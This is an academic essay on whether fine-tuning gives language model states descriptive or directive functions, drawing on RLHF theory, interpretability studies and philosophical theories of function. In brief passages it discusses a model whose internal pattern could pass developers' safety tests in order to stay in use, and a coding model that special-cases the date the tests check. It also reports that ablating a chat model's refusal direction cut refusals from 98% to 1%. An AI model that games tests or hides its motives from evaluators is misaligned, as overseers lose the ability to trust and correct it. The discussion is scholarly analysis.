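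Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that RLHF with a KL penalty is better described as matching a target distribution than as maximising reward. Maximising reward without the penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, and in practice it makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent. Other methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as RLHF. Korbak et al. conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

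Some evidence suggests that tuned models resemble reweighted predictors. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The two versions' token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens of a response and stayed close afterwards. Starting the base model's response with the right opening words had about the same benefit as 100 steps of reinforcement learning for one model and 50 steps for another.

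Korbak and colleagues' proof concerns which probabilities are best, but a state's function depends on why training kept it. The proof therefore doesn't show that RLHF only teaches a model to predict good replies, in which case the model's states might all be descriptive. Developers could also get a refusal rate of 65% by training a model to predict transcripts in which 65% of such requests are refused. Training would have kept that model's states because they helped it match the transcripts, whereas RLHF keeps states because the replies they led to scored well. The two models could give identical probabilities and still have states with different functions. The result therefore doesn't rule out the directive reading, but it shows that the final probabilities can't establish it.

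It is also unclear what would make the supposed prediction true. If the developers doubled β to 1, the best probability of refusing would fall from 0.65 to 0.40, although nobody would have learned anything new about which replies are good. In ordinary inference, people can't set the strength of their evidence according to how much they want to change their beliefs. One could build β into the definition of a good reply, but the developers would then be setting the target, and the model would be right only in the sense of meeting their specification.

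The description must change again when chance affects the result. In the earlier chess example, a trap wins 20% of games and loses the rest, while a sound move wins 15% and draws the rest. Suppose the two moves start equally likely, the reward is the number of points and β is 0.1. If we treat each game's result as evidence of which move was played, a high-scoring game has a 56% chance of containing the trap, because the trap accounts for more of the wins. Reward training with a drift penalty instead favours the move with the higher average reward, and its best policy plays the sound move 98% of the time.

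To keep the Bayesian reading, we would have to say the model predicts a move chosen for its average result. That is correct, but it again refers to the consequences of the model's own choices, which were the reason for thinking that reward gives directive functions. The case also differs from that of the Decision Transformer, which learned to predict moves from the results of games already played.

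The reading also doesn't cover all current practice, since neither Dong and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues used a drift penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. A model whose training is stopped early may stay close to its starting point without approaching the probabilities in the proof.

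### A refusal as a desire or an expectation

Some of the AI researchers who proposed the informal contrast between base models and chatbots see no difference between calling a refusal a desire and calling it a firm expectation. Korbak and colleagues' result helps explain this view's appeal, since a model can reach the same 65% refusal rate by predicting refusals or by being rewarded for them.

When the model explains how to make the gas after all, the descriptions place the error differently. If the state is an expectation, it was wrong about what the assistant would write, and the reply is a reason to revise it, whereas if the state is directive, the error is in the reply.

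Researchers could test this by giving the model a conversation in which the assistant has already answered several requests of this kind. An expectation that this assistant will refuse should weaken, while a directive state should still lead the model to refuse the next request, or even to stop halfway through an answer. But a good predictor might write the same thing if it had learned from its training text that assistants sometimes catch themselves and apologise. A directive state might also stop working in unfamiliar conversations. The experiment could make one description more plausible, but the model's training history would still matter.

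If developers used only demonstrations written by people or other models to teach a model to refuse, the fixed-target argument applies. Training kept the state because it predicted the refusals in the demonstrations, so "expectation" is the better word, even though the state now causes refusals. If the model first refused by chance and RLHF then made refusals more likely because they scored well, the state has a directive function, at least on the weaker reading. It would satisfy the stronger reading if it could also keep the recipe out of the reply in other ways, such as changing the subject or giving only safety advice. Even then, it might not be a desire in Butlin's sense, because a desire in that sense must play a role in practical reasoning.

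Most chatbots have been through both kinds of training. Demonstrations could produce a state that predicts "the assistant refuses this request", and RLHF could then strengthen that state because the refusals it led to were rewarded. The result would be a two-way representation, both an expectation and a directive, much like a person's intention to be in Leeds on Friday. It would direct the model to refuse, and the model could also rely on the coming refusal when planning the rest of the reply, for example by leading up to the number of a poison helpline. This requires reward training to have reused the state that the demonstrations produced, rather than building a separate one that overrides it.

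## What changes inside a model during fine-tuning

Researchers can compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find out whether fine-tuning reuses old states or builds new ones. These comparisons alone don't establish what function a state has.

Suppose an electrician connects a smoke detector to a sprinkler system. The detector works as it did before, but it now also has the function of starting the sprinklers. Similarly, a base model might have a pattern of activity that occurs when someone in a text asks for something dangerous, and pretraining might have kept it because it helps predict the reply. If fine-tuning strengthens the connections from this pattern to refusals, the pattern can gain a function without changing. Training can also replace one pattern with another that has the same function, so a new state needn't have a new kind of function.

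### How much of the network changes

The crudest way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to count the parameters that changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for models trained with seven reinforcement learning algorithms, counting DPO as one. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with 6–15% in supervised fine-tuning. The changes reached nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models.

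The number of parameters that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged is an uncertain guide to whether it leaves most of a model's states alone and puts them to new uses, because the count depends heavily on rounding. Developers usually store parameters in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test designed for this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent stability under reinforcement learning disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

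Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why most stored weights stay the same after an update. Each step computes a nonzero change for about 99% of parameters, but a parameter has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that, at higher precision, only 0.54% of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights stayed the same after an update. Small changes can also accumulate, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the proportion of unchanged parameters falls as training continues.

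Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in one layer, 55–60% of the parameters that changed in either run changed in both, against 37–47% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning also disturbed the strongest directions in the model's weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning did. These results fit the idea that old states survive, but we can infer little from them about what those states do. Changing one connection can give an old state a new effect, and thousands of small changes may leave every state's function unchanged. If the number of changed parameters measured new functions, supervised fine-tuning would add far more of them than reinforcement learning.

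### Knowledge, truth and refusal

Comparing the states themselves is more informative. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two fine-tuned versions, one fine-tuned only on demonstrations and the other the chat model released by Meta, Llama's developer. The paper also reports similar tests on Mistral models.

To find where the models store facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the activity at one position from the true statement into the model as it processed the false one, and measured how far this moved its verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The positions that mattered were nearly the same in the base and fine-tuned Llama models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. However, before comparing the models, they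 set effects in the weaker half of the range to zero, which hides small differences.

Activity copied from the base model into the fine-tuned models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. So the fine-tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Du and colleagues then looked for a direction that represents truth by subtracting a model's average activity over false statements from its average over true ones. The resulting vectors were very similar in the base and fine-tuned models. On a fine-tuned model, a classifier built from the base model's vector was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than one built from the fine-tuned model's own vector, and was often slightly more accurate. Adding the base model's vector to a fine-tuned model's activity flipped its true-or-false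 verdicts about as well as adding the fine-tuned model's own vector.

These results make the argument from post-training more plausible in one respect, since states that carry information about the facts seem to survive fine-tuning. But a state would also survive if fine-tuning had not affected it. The meaning of the direction also isn't entirely clear. The researchers measured it just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so it could partly be a state for producing the word.

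Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then removed this direction while the model responded to harmful requests, or added it during harmless ones. The table shows how often each Llama model refused.

| Model | Harmful requests, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
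|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 17% | 59% | 59% |
| Demonstrations only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Meta's chat model | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |

The base model already refuses about a fifth of harmful requests. Du and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that a refusal direction taken from a chat model works in its base model. Fine-tuning therefore didn't create refusal from nothing. But the base model's own refusal direction has little in common with those found after fine-tuning and hardly affects Meta's chat model, which suggests that the chat model's refusals depend mainly on a different state.

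The model trained only on demonstrations is harder to interpret. It keeps refusing when the base direction is removed, yet adding that direction makes it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base direction may mostly mark a request as harmful, since the researchers computed it from requests, not refusals. Demonstrations might then have given this existing state a new effect, triggering refusal, alongside other mechanisms that cause refusal.

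The 99% figure also shows that a model can learn to refuse almost every harmful request without any reward. Under the fixed-target argument, "expectation" describes this model's refusal state better than "directive" does. Meta's model was trained differently, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reward because Meta didn't start from this demonstration-trained model.

Fine-tuning can also leave an old state in place and bypass it. According to Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that DPO made a model less toxic by teaching it many small adjustments that bypass the components that promote toxic text, without removing those components. If reward training does the same to an expectation learned from demonstrations, that expectation could remain in the network while a separate state controls the reply.

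### An old state that gains a new effect

The clearest example of an old state with new work concerns backtracking, where a model stops in the middle of a problem and tries another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from text written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. (This is Jake Ward, not the philosopher who proposed the flexibility test.)

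The researchers gave the same reasoning texts to the base and fine-tuned models and recorded each model's activity shortly before the points where the text backtracked. They then subtracted the model's average activity elsewhere in the texts to get one vector for each model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the base model's vector to the fine-tuned model's activity made the fine-tuned model backtrack about as much as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

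The vector from the base model also didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. It might be active when a line of reasoning looks doubtful. On that reading, the base model already had a state that helped it recognise doubtful reasoning in a text, and fine-tuning connected that state to a response. This resembles Shea's example of the rat that learns to turn on a light, when its internal state had previously only described the light.

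The evidence is limited because the study covers one pair of models and measures backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". Adding random noise also produced some of these words. The direction was also active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so it is probably only one of several contributors to backtracking.

Even if the interpretation is right, the new effect doesn't establish a directive function, because the fine-tuned model learned to backtrack by predicting DeepSeek-R1's text.

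### A signal of how well things are going

Reward might have a more distinctive effect on states that evaluate what the model is doing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. If the rule is to include a dash, a player that has worked this out writes something like "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers subtracted the model's average activity on the words before the dash from its average on the words after it.

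The value axis is the result averaged over all the conversations. It separated the later words from the earlier ones very well under 25 new rules. An axis that mostly tracked the model's position in a paragraph might pass this test too, but the value axis also behaved as expected in quite different tasks.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, activity along the axis was higher when the model considered its answer correct, and it dropped just before the model backtracked. Activity was also higher for working code than for versions with errors, by a large margin when the lines were shuffled and a smaller one for ordinary bugs.

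When steered towards the high-value end of the axis, the model backtracked less, was more likely to predict that its answer would be correct, and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When steered towards the low-value end, it backtracked more and filled its code with rambling explanations.

A low value thus seems to mean something like "this isn't working" and to lead the model to try something else. If it both describes the failure and directs the change, it is a two-way representation.

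In slides on valenced experience, Butlin proposes that a state that evaluates something must track whether the thing is good or bad and must motivate a suitable response, such as continuing or stopping an action. The value axis appears to meet both conditions.

The steering experiments don't show that the state is partly directive, however, because beliefs affect behaviour too. Steering towards low value might make the model falsely represent its approach as failing, and other parts of the network could then use that representation in selecting an action. Jiang and colleagues also didn't investigate whether pretraining or later training produced the state. Pretraining could have produced it as a forecast that a correction will follow, since writers who have made a mistake often go on to correct it.

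In two of their results, fine-tuning does change what activates the axis. They used DPO to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value in the list in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When asked to use their preferred word in naming variables, these models also wrote code with fewer comments, although the training had nothing to do with code. But increasing the value of a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis therefore seems to represent how the model's own work is going rather than which options are desirable.

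The other result comes from 57,432 prompts people had written for chatbots. In the chat model, requests to extract information from a passage made up 33% of the quarter of prompts with the highest value on the axis and none of the quarter with the lowest. The base model showed no such trend. Fine-tuning may have taught the model which requests it handles well, or the base model may represent the same thing along a different direction, since the researchers found the axis in the chat model.

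Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, provide better evidence that such a state exists before reward training. They trained models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, rewarding them for reaching a ruler and penalizing them for reaching a card index. They then computed one vector for moves that led to the ruler and another for moves that led to the card index, and tested both outside the maze.

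The penalty vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The reward vector had roughly the opposite effects. Swapping the emoji didn't change these results, so they didn't depend on associations with rulers. In a forum summary of *How's it going?*, Han adds that vectors from the trained models had the same effects in models that hadn't been trained on the maze, including some that had only been pretrained. The vectors also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics questions.

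However, this axis tracked whether the model was heading for the ruler only in the maze-trained models. Maze training seems to have made an existing state respond to something new, whereas learning from DeepSeek-R1 gave an existing state a new effect.

The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports that the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so a model can start using this state without reward. The two kinds of training could still give the state different functions, because only reward depends on the results of the model's own moves.

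### Temporal-difference signals without reward training

Earlier work had found signals related to reward in a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. They looked for a signal like the temporal-difference error that DQN uses to adjust its estimates of future reward. Llama's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the examples in its prompt.

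In one task, the model made two choices in a row and received a reward only after the second. Over 30 rounds, it often found the best pair of choices. The researchers analyzed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into simpler features. They found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a standard learning algorithm. Switching that feature off made the model do worse and behave less like the algorithm.

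In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a separate agent that had learned to cross a five-by-five grid. Several of Llama's features correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agent's temporal-difference errors. Switching off four of these features made the predictions clearly less accurate, while switching off four unrelated features made little difference. The signals had a descriptive use here because they helped Llama predict what another agent would do.

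The last task involved no reward at all. Llama read a list of places visited on a random walk through a network and predicted the next one. One way to learn such a network is to keep a record, M(s), of how often each place tends to come up after place s, with later visits counting for less. The error used to update this record is

δ = 1(s) + γ M(s′) − M(s)

where 1(s) marks the current place, s′ is the next place, and γ discounts later visits. This has the same form as the error for reward, with places visited instead of points earned. The best-matching feature in Llama had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of how surprising each step was. Switching it off reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%.

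Picking the best match from many features tends to inflate correlations, but the effects of switching the features off make a coincidence less likely. A temporal-difference signal can help a model predict text, and in the last task it concerned only which places come after which. It is therefore poor evidence that reward shaped a model or that the model has a directive state.

### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

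Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied fine-tuning through what models say. They used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A speaker has tasted someone's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and chooses among eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of choosing description u is proportional to

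exp(α [ω₁ · information(u) + ω₂ · kindness(u) + ω₃ · impression(u)])

The first term measures how well the listener could infer the true rating, the second how good the implied rating would make the listener feel, and the third how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights ω set how much each term counts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

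Suppose the cake deserves one star and we ignore the third term. A listener who hears "terrible" assigns a probability of 0.8 to one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 0.3 and 2.2. With α at 5 and weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness, the speaker says "terrible" 87% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, this falls to 26%. Researchers can estimate which weights would best explain a language model's choices.

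Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights repeatedly while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on two preference datasets, using both DPO and a standard form of RLHF on each. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen generally kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset. Data that emphasised harmlessness moved both models towards kindness but didn't remove the difference between them.

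One measure, the balance of honesty and kindness that the models projected, did converge under RLHF. It ended at about 0.7 for every combination, where 1 means purely informative. Under DPO, it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The starting model therefore had a lasting influence on most of the weights, but not on every weight under every method.

Murthy and colleagues attribute this influence partly to pretraining data. But their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and all of them received another round of supervised fine-tuning before the preference training, so the differences could come from those stages. An experiment that started from base models and gave each the same instruction tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

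We would expect the rapid early shift if preference training gave existing states more or less influence, but a model could also learn a new state quickly. The fitted weights can't show which of these happened, because they summarise the model's choices and needn't correspond to anything inside it. They don't show a direction of fit either, because a model that only predicted what a tactful person would say about the cake would get the same weights as one trained through reward to spare the baker's feelings.

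## Which part of a model's history counts as selection

A model that predicts tactful remarks and a model that learned through reward to spare people's feelings can say the same things about the cake. They differ in why they have the states that produce those remarks. All four propositions therefore assume that training, like evolution, is a process that gives states functions. Evolution is the standard example, and training a neural network differs from it in several ways. Some philosophers think these differences don't matter. Others would count only part of training as selection, or would look for a model's functions somewhere else.

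### Whether gradient descent selects anything

In evolution, many organisms exist at once, vary partly through random mutation, and leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent works on a single set of parameters, calculates which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude that it is irrelevant that mutations are random and training updates are not, because both processes set a goal that a trait can serve well or badly. This seems right, since a trait's function depends on why it survived and not on how it first arose.

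The absence of rivals is a bigger problem, because *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) defines a trait's function as an activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than others in a population. Persisting is enough, so the trait doesn't have to copy itself. For example, some connections in a brain outlast others because of what they do, and an infant may come to prefer a piercing cry because it brings the father more reliably than a softer one.

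The population requirement is meant to keep rocks from having functions. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach before the hard ones, so hardness explains which rocks remain, but nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach don't affect one another's survival. Critics pointed out that rocks in a rockfall or a tumbler do, because the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Animals drinking from the same pool meet this condition because each leaves less water for the rest, but rocks in a tumbler don't use anything up.

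A language model in training has only one set of parameters, and each version overwrites the one before. If there is a population, it probably consists of patterns inside the network. Suppose two patterns could each raise the probability p of the correct next token. The model calculates this probability from a score for each token, and the pretraining loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p. At a probability of 0.1, the strength is 0.9. Once one pattern has raised the probability to 0.9, the strength is only 0.1, so the other pattern gets a ninth of the original push. Prediction error is therefore a little like a limited resource that the patterns compete for. Many training runs also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, so a pattern that no longer lowers the loss tends to fade.

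On this reading, gradient descent might satisfy Garson's definition, but someone has to decide what counts as one pattern, which could be a direction in the model's activity, a group of connections or a whole layer. Garson rejects some rival definitions of a population because they let the investigator choose its boundaries, whereas functions are supposed to exist regardless of what anyone thinks. Garson does tolerate some vagueness, so having to choose what counts as a pattern may not rule out gradient descent.

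Reinforcement learning fits the definition more easily. When the coding model makes eight attempts to repair the invoice program, the attempts are clearly rivals. Making one kind of attempt more likely makes the others less likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The successful repairs prevail over the others, much as the piercing cry does. A strict follower of Garson could therefore accept that reward training confers functions but doubt that pretraining does. This contrast between the stages would differ from the one in propositions (2) and (4), since it might leave a base model's states with no functions at all.

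Shea's account applies to a single system, without a population. An output has a stabilised function if producing it before has contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it now. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping. These functions belong to what the whole system does. Internal states get their content by helping to explain how the system does it, so there is no need to count patterns.

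This also helps with an unresolved question about accuracy training, which may only give more influence to a state that pretraining built. On Shea's account, the state can acquire content from accuracy training without changing, if that training stabilised accurate answers and the state helps to explain how the model produces them.

But the learning has to involve feedback. Shea says that when people pick up a behaviour just by seeing others do it, feedback has not stabilised it. Similarly, when an animal merely learns that two stimuli go together, the association has only the vague function of tracking something useful until the animal uses it to guide behaviour. Pretraining provides feedback on each prediction through the loss, but none on what happens when the model writes. Shea's requirement therefore supports much the same conclusion as the fixed-target argument, that predicting is a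 function of the base model and steering the text is a side effect.

Both accounts also deal with Søgaard's case of a model so good that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Selection can operate without changing anything, as long as it makes a difference to what persists. Garson mentions a bird, the ruff, in which selection may hold a rare type of male at about 1% of males. If every attempt earns the same reward and the algorithm makes no update, no attempt has gained on any other, and the model's states keep whatever functions they had. It would be different if training on other tasks had been eroding those states and the reward had repaired the damage, because the reward would then help explain why they are still there.

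### Whether the standard has to concern the world

Someone might accept all this and still count as selection only the stages whose standard of success depends on the world. If how things are outside language never affects a process, it is hard to see how the process could favour a state for tracking them. The 2023 draft by Coelho Mollo and Millière came close to this view by singling out models trained with RLHF.

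As a view about selection, though, this confuses whether training selected a state with what training selected it for. A reward for writing exactly three bullet points selects states as much as any other reward does. The restriction makes more sense as a condition on subject matter, under which a state can have the function of tracking some part of the world only if that part affected what training kept. Pretraining can sometimes meet this condition, because facts affect what people write. The condition doesn't settle direction of fit either, since training for accuracy depends on the world and still produces descriptive functions.

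### Learning from a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a kind of selection that changes no parameters. During in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They treat pretraining as an outer loop that teaches a model how to learn, and prompt processing as an inner loop in which it learns a particular task. Their example is an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, whose prompts paired colour words such as "cyan" with numerical colour codes. The right code for a new word depends on what colour the word stands for, so the task involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think working through such examples should select the patterns of activity that suit the task.

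They also cite von Oswald and colleagues, who found that networks trained to predict sequences can carry out a form of gradient descent while they read. A small example shows how this is possible. The prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks what goes with 3. Consider a learner that predicts y = wx, starts with w = 0, and takes one gradient step to reduce its squared error on the examples. It arrives at

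w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.2, then w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. Attention can reach the same answer without ever storing w. It adds up the earlier answers, weighting each by the product of its own input and the new one: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

Anyone who counts gradient descent during training as selection will find it hard to exclude in-context learning, because the arithmetic is the same. Shea allows functions to rest on very recent learning, in some cases on a single episode, so in-context learning may still count even though its result disappears with the prompt.

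The colour experiment provides a better reason for caution. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, GPT-3 could give codes for blues after seeing only reds. It must already have had some record of how colours relate, and the prompt only connected that record to the codes. The prompt also supplied the right answers, so nothing the model wrote affected what it learned. Like pretraining, learning from the prompt could at most stabilise states for matching something.

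Feedback on the model's own choices is different. In Demircan and colleagues' two-choice task, Llama became more likely to make the best choices because those choices had earned points. If this is learning with feedback in Shea's sense, a model trained only on text acquired a directive function from its prompt. Proposition (2) could still be true, because it is about what pretraining gives a model, but a directive function would no longer be a sign that a model had been trained on reward.

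One can resist this conclusion with Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. As Garson explains it, a mechanism with a function can give derived functions to the things it produces to perform that function. Pretraining favoured in-context learning because in-context learning improved predictions. A state that Llama forms during the game would then have the derived function of predicting how this player's record will continue, and that function is descriptive.

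Researchers could get some evidence by starting the prompt with 20 rounds in which a player keeps choosing badly despite the rewards, then letting the model continue. A model that forecasts the player well would keep choosing badly, whereas a model that had learned from the rewards would improve. A mixed result is quite likely, and a forecaster might also expect the player to improve eventually.

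### Selection after training

Developers test several candidate models, release some and drop others. They run many copies of the released models, and may train the next generation on what those copies write. Some AI safety researchers treat this whole process as behavioural selection and use it to predict a model's motivations. They ask what behaviour a pattern inside a model would cause, and whether that behaviour would help the pattern keep its influence once the model is in use.

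Both reward during training and the developers' later decisions affect which patterns persist. A pattern that pursues reward at any cost might do very well in training. But if the developers then test the model by offering a high reward for something harmful, they will see the pattern and may retrain the model or never release it. A pattern that aims at staying in use would pass that test. Deployment decisions can therefore favour patterns that training on reward alone would not.

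This process fits Garson's definition better than gradient descent does. Candidate models are separate individuals of the same type, and they compete for computing power and users. Deploying a model also involves copying it, which traditional theories of function require.

Selection among deployed models might also give their states functions that ordinary fine-tuning can't. Raters usually judge advice about a dripping tap before anyone has tried it. But a company might keep a model in service because customers whose taps stopped dripping kept paying for the model. The repairs would then help explain why the model is still in use, which is a reason to say that some of its states have the function of getting taps repaired. That function would be directive and would concern the world.

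But if a developer chooses between two models that differ in a hundred ways, the choice preserves the better model's useless states along with the state that made it better. Shea notes that survival likewise preserves all of an organism's dispositions, whichever of them kept it alive. Crediting one state would require a longer record, in which similar states had helped one model after another. Shea also restricts functions based on survival to organisms. Otherwise, a leaking gas hose would have the function of leaking if the gas poisoned everyone who came to mend it. There is no more reason to attribute a function to a model that stays in use because it is expensive to replace than to attribute one to the hose.

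Developers can select particular states by using customers' results as a training signal. This is another stage of training on reward, but the reward depends unusually directly on what happens in the world.

### What people use the model for

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, explains AI systems' functions without appealing to their history. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history.) It argues against accounts including those of Butlin, of Coelho Mollo and Millière, and of Goldstein and Levinstein. Because AI systems are artefacts, it argues, human intentions help to fix their functions. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to this. On this account, if people use a chatbot to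 answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

Hurshman objected that engineers can't give functions to the parts of a neural network, because they don't know what the parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this. According to the abstract, forming these structures was still the minerals' function, because that was how they served the builders' purpose.

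Like historical functions, deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. According to the abstract, they also have an advantage over historical functions, because researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know how those states contribute to the tasks people now use the model for. Those tasks may differ from what training favoured.

On this view, direction of fit also depends on use. If someone has a base model play White, its state for "knight on f5" contributes by getting the knight there, so the state is directive. If a historian uses the same model to estimate what a player did in a game with an incomplete record, the state is descriptive. Proposition (2) would remain true of what pretraining gives, but we could learn little from it about a base model in use.

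This view can't explain where meaning originally comes from, because it relies on intentions, which already have content. Shea accepts design as a source of functions but sets it aside for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière have the same reason to reject it, since they want meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The objection isn't a problem for someone who only wants to describe what a model's states do for its users.

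Unwanted states are a more awkward problem. Suppose a coding model has a state that makes it write a special case for the one date the tests check. The special case doesn't help with anything that the developers or users want, so the state has no deployment function and, on this view, no content that depends on one. Yet researchers looking for failures need to describe states like this. The training history makes that easy, because training kept the state for getting the tests to pass. At least in this case, the historical account seems more relevant to the researchers' work.

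### How the model works now

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider five conditions on representation: a state should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. Only the last condition concerns a model's history, and they think language models meet it.

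The case for desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* depends on present behaviour. The main question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and the paper finds the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. The introduction to the 2024 preprint stated that representations and dispositions to act would together be sufficient for this kind of psychology, but the introduction to the 2026 version no longer includes that sentence.

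If present structure is what matters, a state's direction of fit depends on how the state works now. A descriptive state should change when the evidence changes, and a directive one should lead the model to change the situation. Researchers can test this without knowing how a company trained its model, which is an advantage because companies often don't publish the details. This approach also suits anyone who mainly wants to predict what the model will do.

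A model's dispositions include its mistakes, so listing its dispositions doesn't show which are mistakes. Shea imagines two monkeys that form by chance, like Swampman. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. When they first form, nothing makes one right and the other wrong, because neither has a past in which reaching for anything benefited it. A coding model that always makes an exception for one date is in a similar position if we look only at its dispositions. Perhaps we could count something as an error if the model would correct it on noticing, but that would leave out errors the model can't detect.

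### When the stages pull in different directions

Most language models go through several kinds of training, so one state can have several histories. Traditional theories of function appeal to recent selection, which suggests that a trait loses an old function once that function stops explaining why the trait is still there. But Garson also allows a trait to have conflicting functions that come from different processes. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make us pursue food and sex, and then acquired, through learning, the function of making us pursue cocaine instead. Garson regards such conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory rather than a problem for it.

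A language model could have a milder version of this conflict. Pretraining might keep a state because it helps the model predict that confused writers will name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Accuracy training might then lead the model to use the same state to give the true capital. If the state keeps both functions, "Sydney" is correct according to the first and mistaken according to the second.

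Whether a state keeps its old function depends partly on the later training objective. RLHF usually penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier version, and a state that helps reproduce the old probabilities keeps this penalty low. RLHF therefore still selects for something close to the old predictions while also selecting for reward, so the new function is added to the old one.

Dong et al. and Damani et al. left out the penalty. Without it, a state from pretraining may survive because it helps to earn reward, or merely because no update has disturbed it. In the second case, the state might be losing its old function, as an organ does when an animal no longer uses it, but nobody has said how many updates that would take.

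A model might also inherit functions from other models. This matters for recent systems whose last training stage was a kind of imitation. K2-Horizon started its last stage with parameters merged from reward-trained experts, so it is plausible that some directive functions came with them. DeepSeek-V4 learned to reproduce its experts' probabilities in its last step, so its states aren't copies of theirs. If functions pass only through copying, this step gave DeepSeek-V4's states the function of matching the experts, and the model could lack the experts' directive functions even if it repairs programs as well as they do. Butlin's network that learns to imitate DQN's moves is a close parallel.

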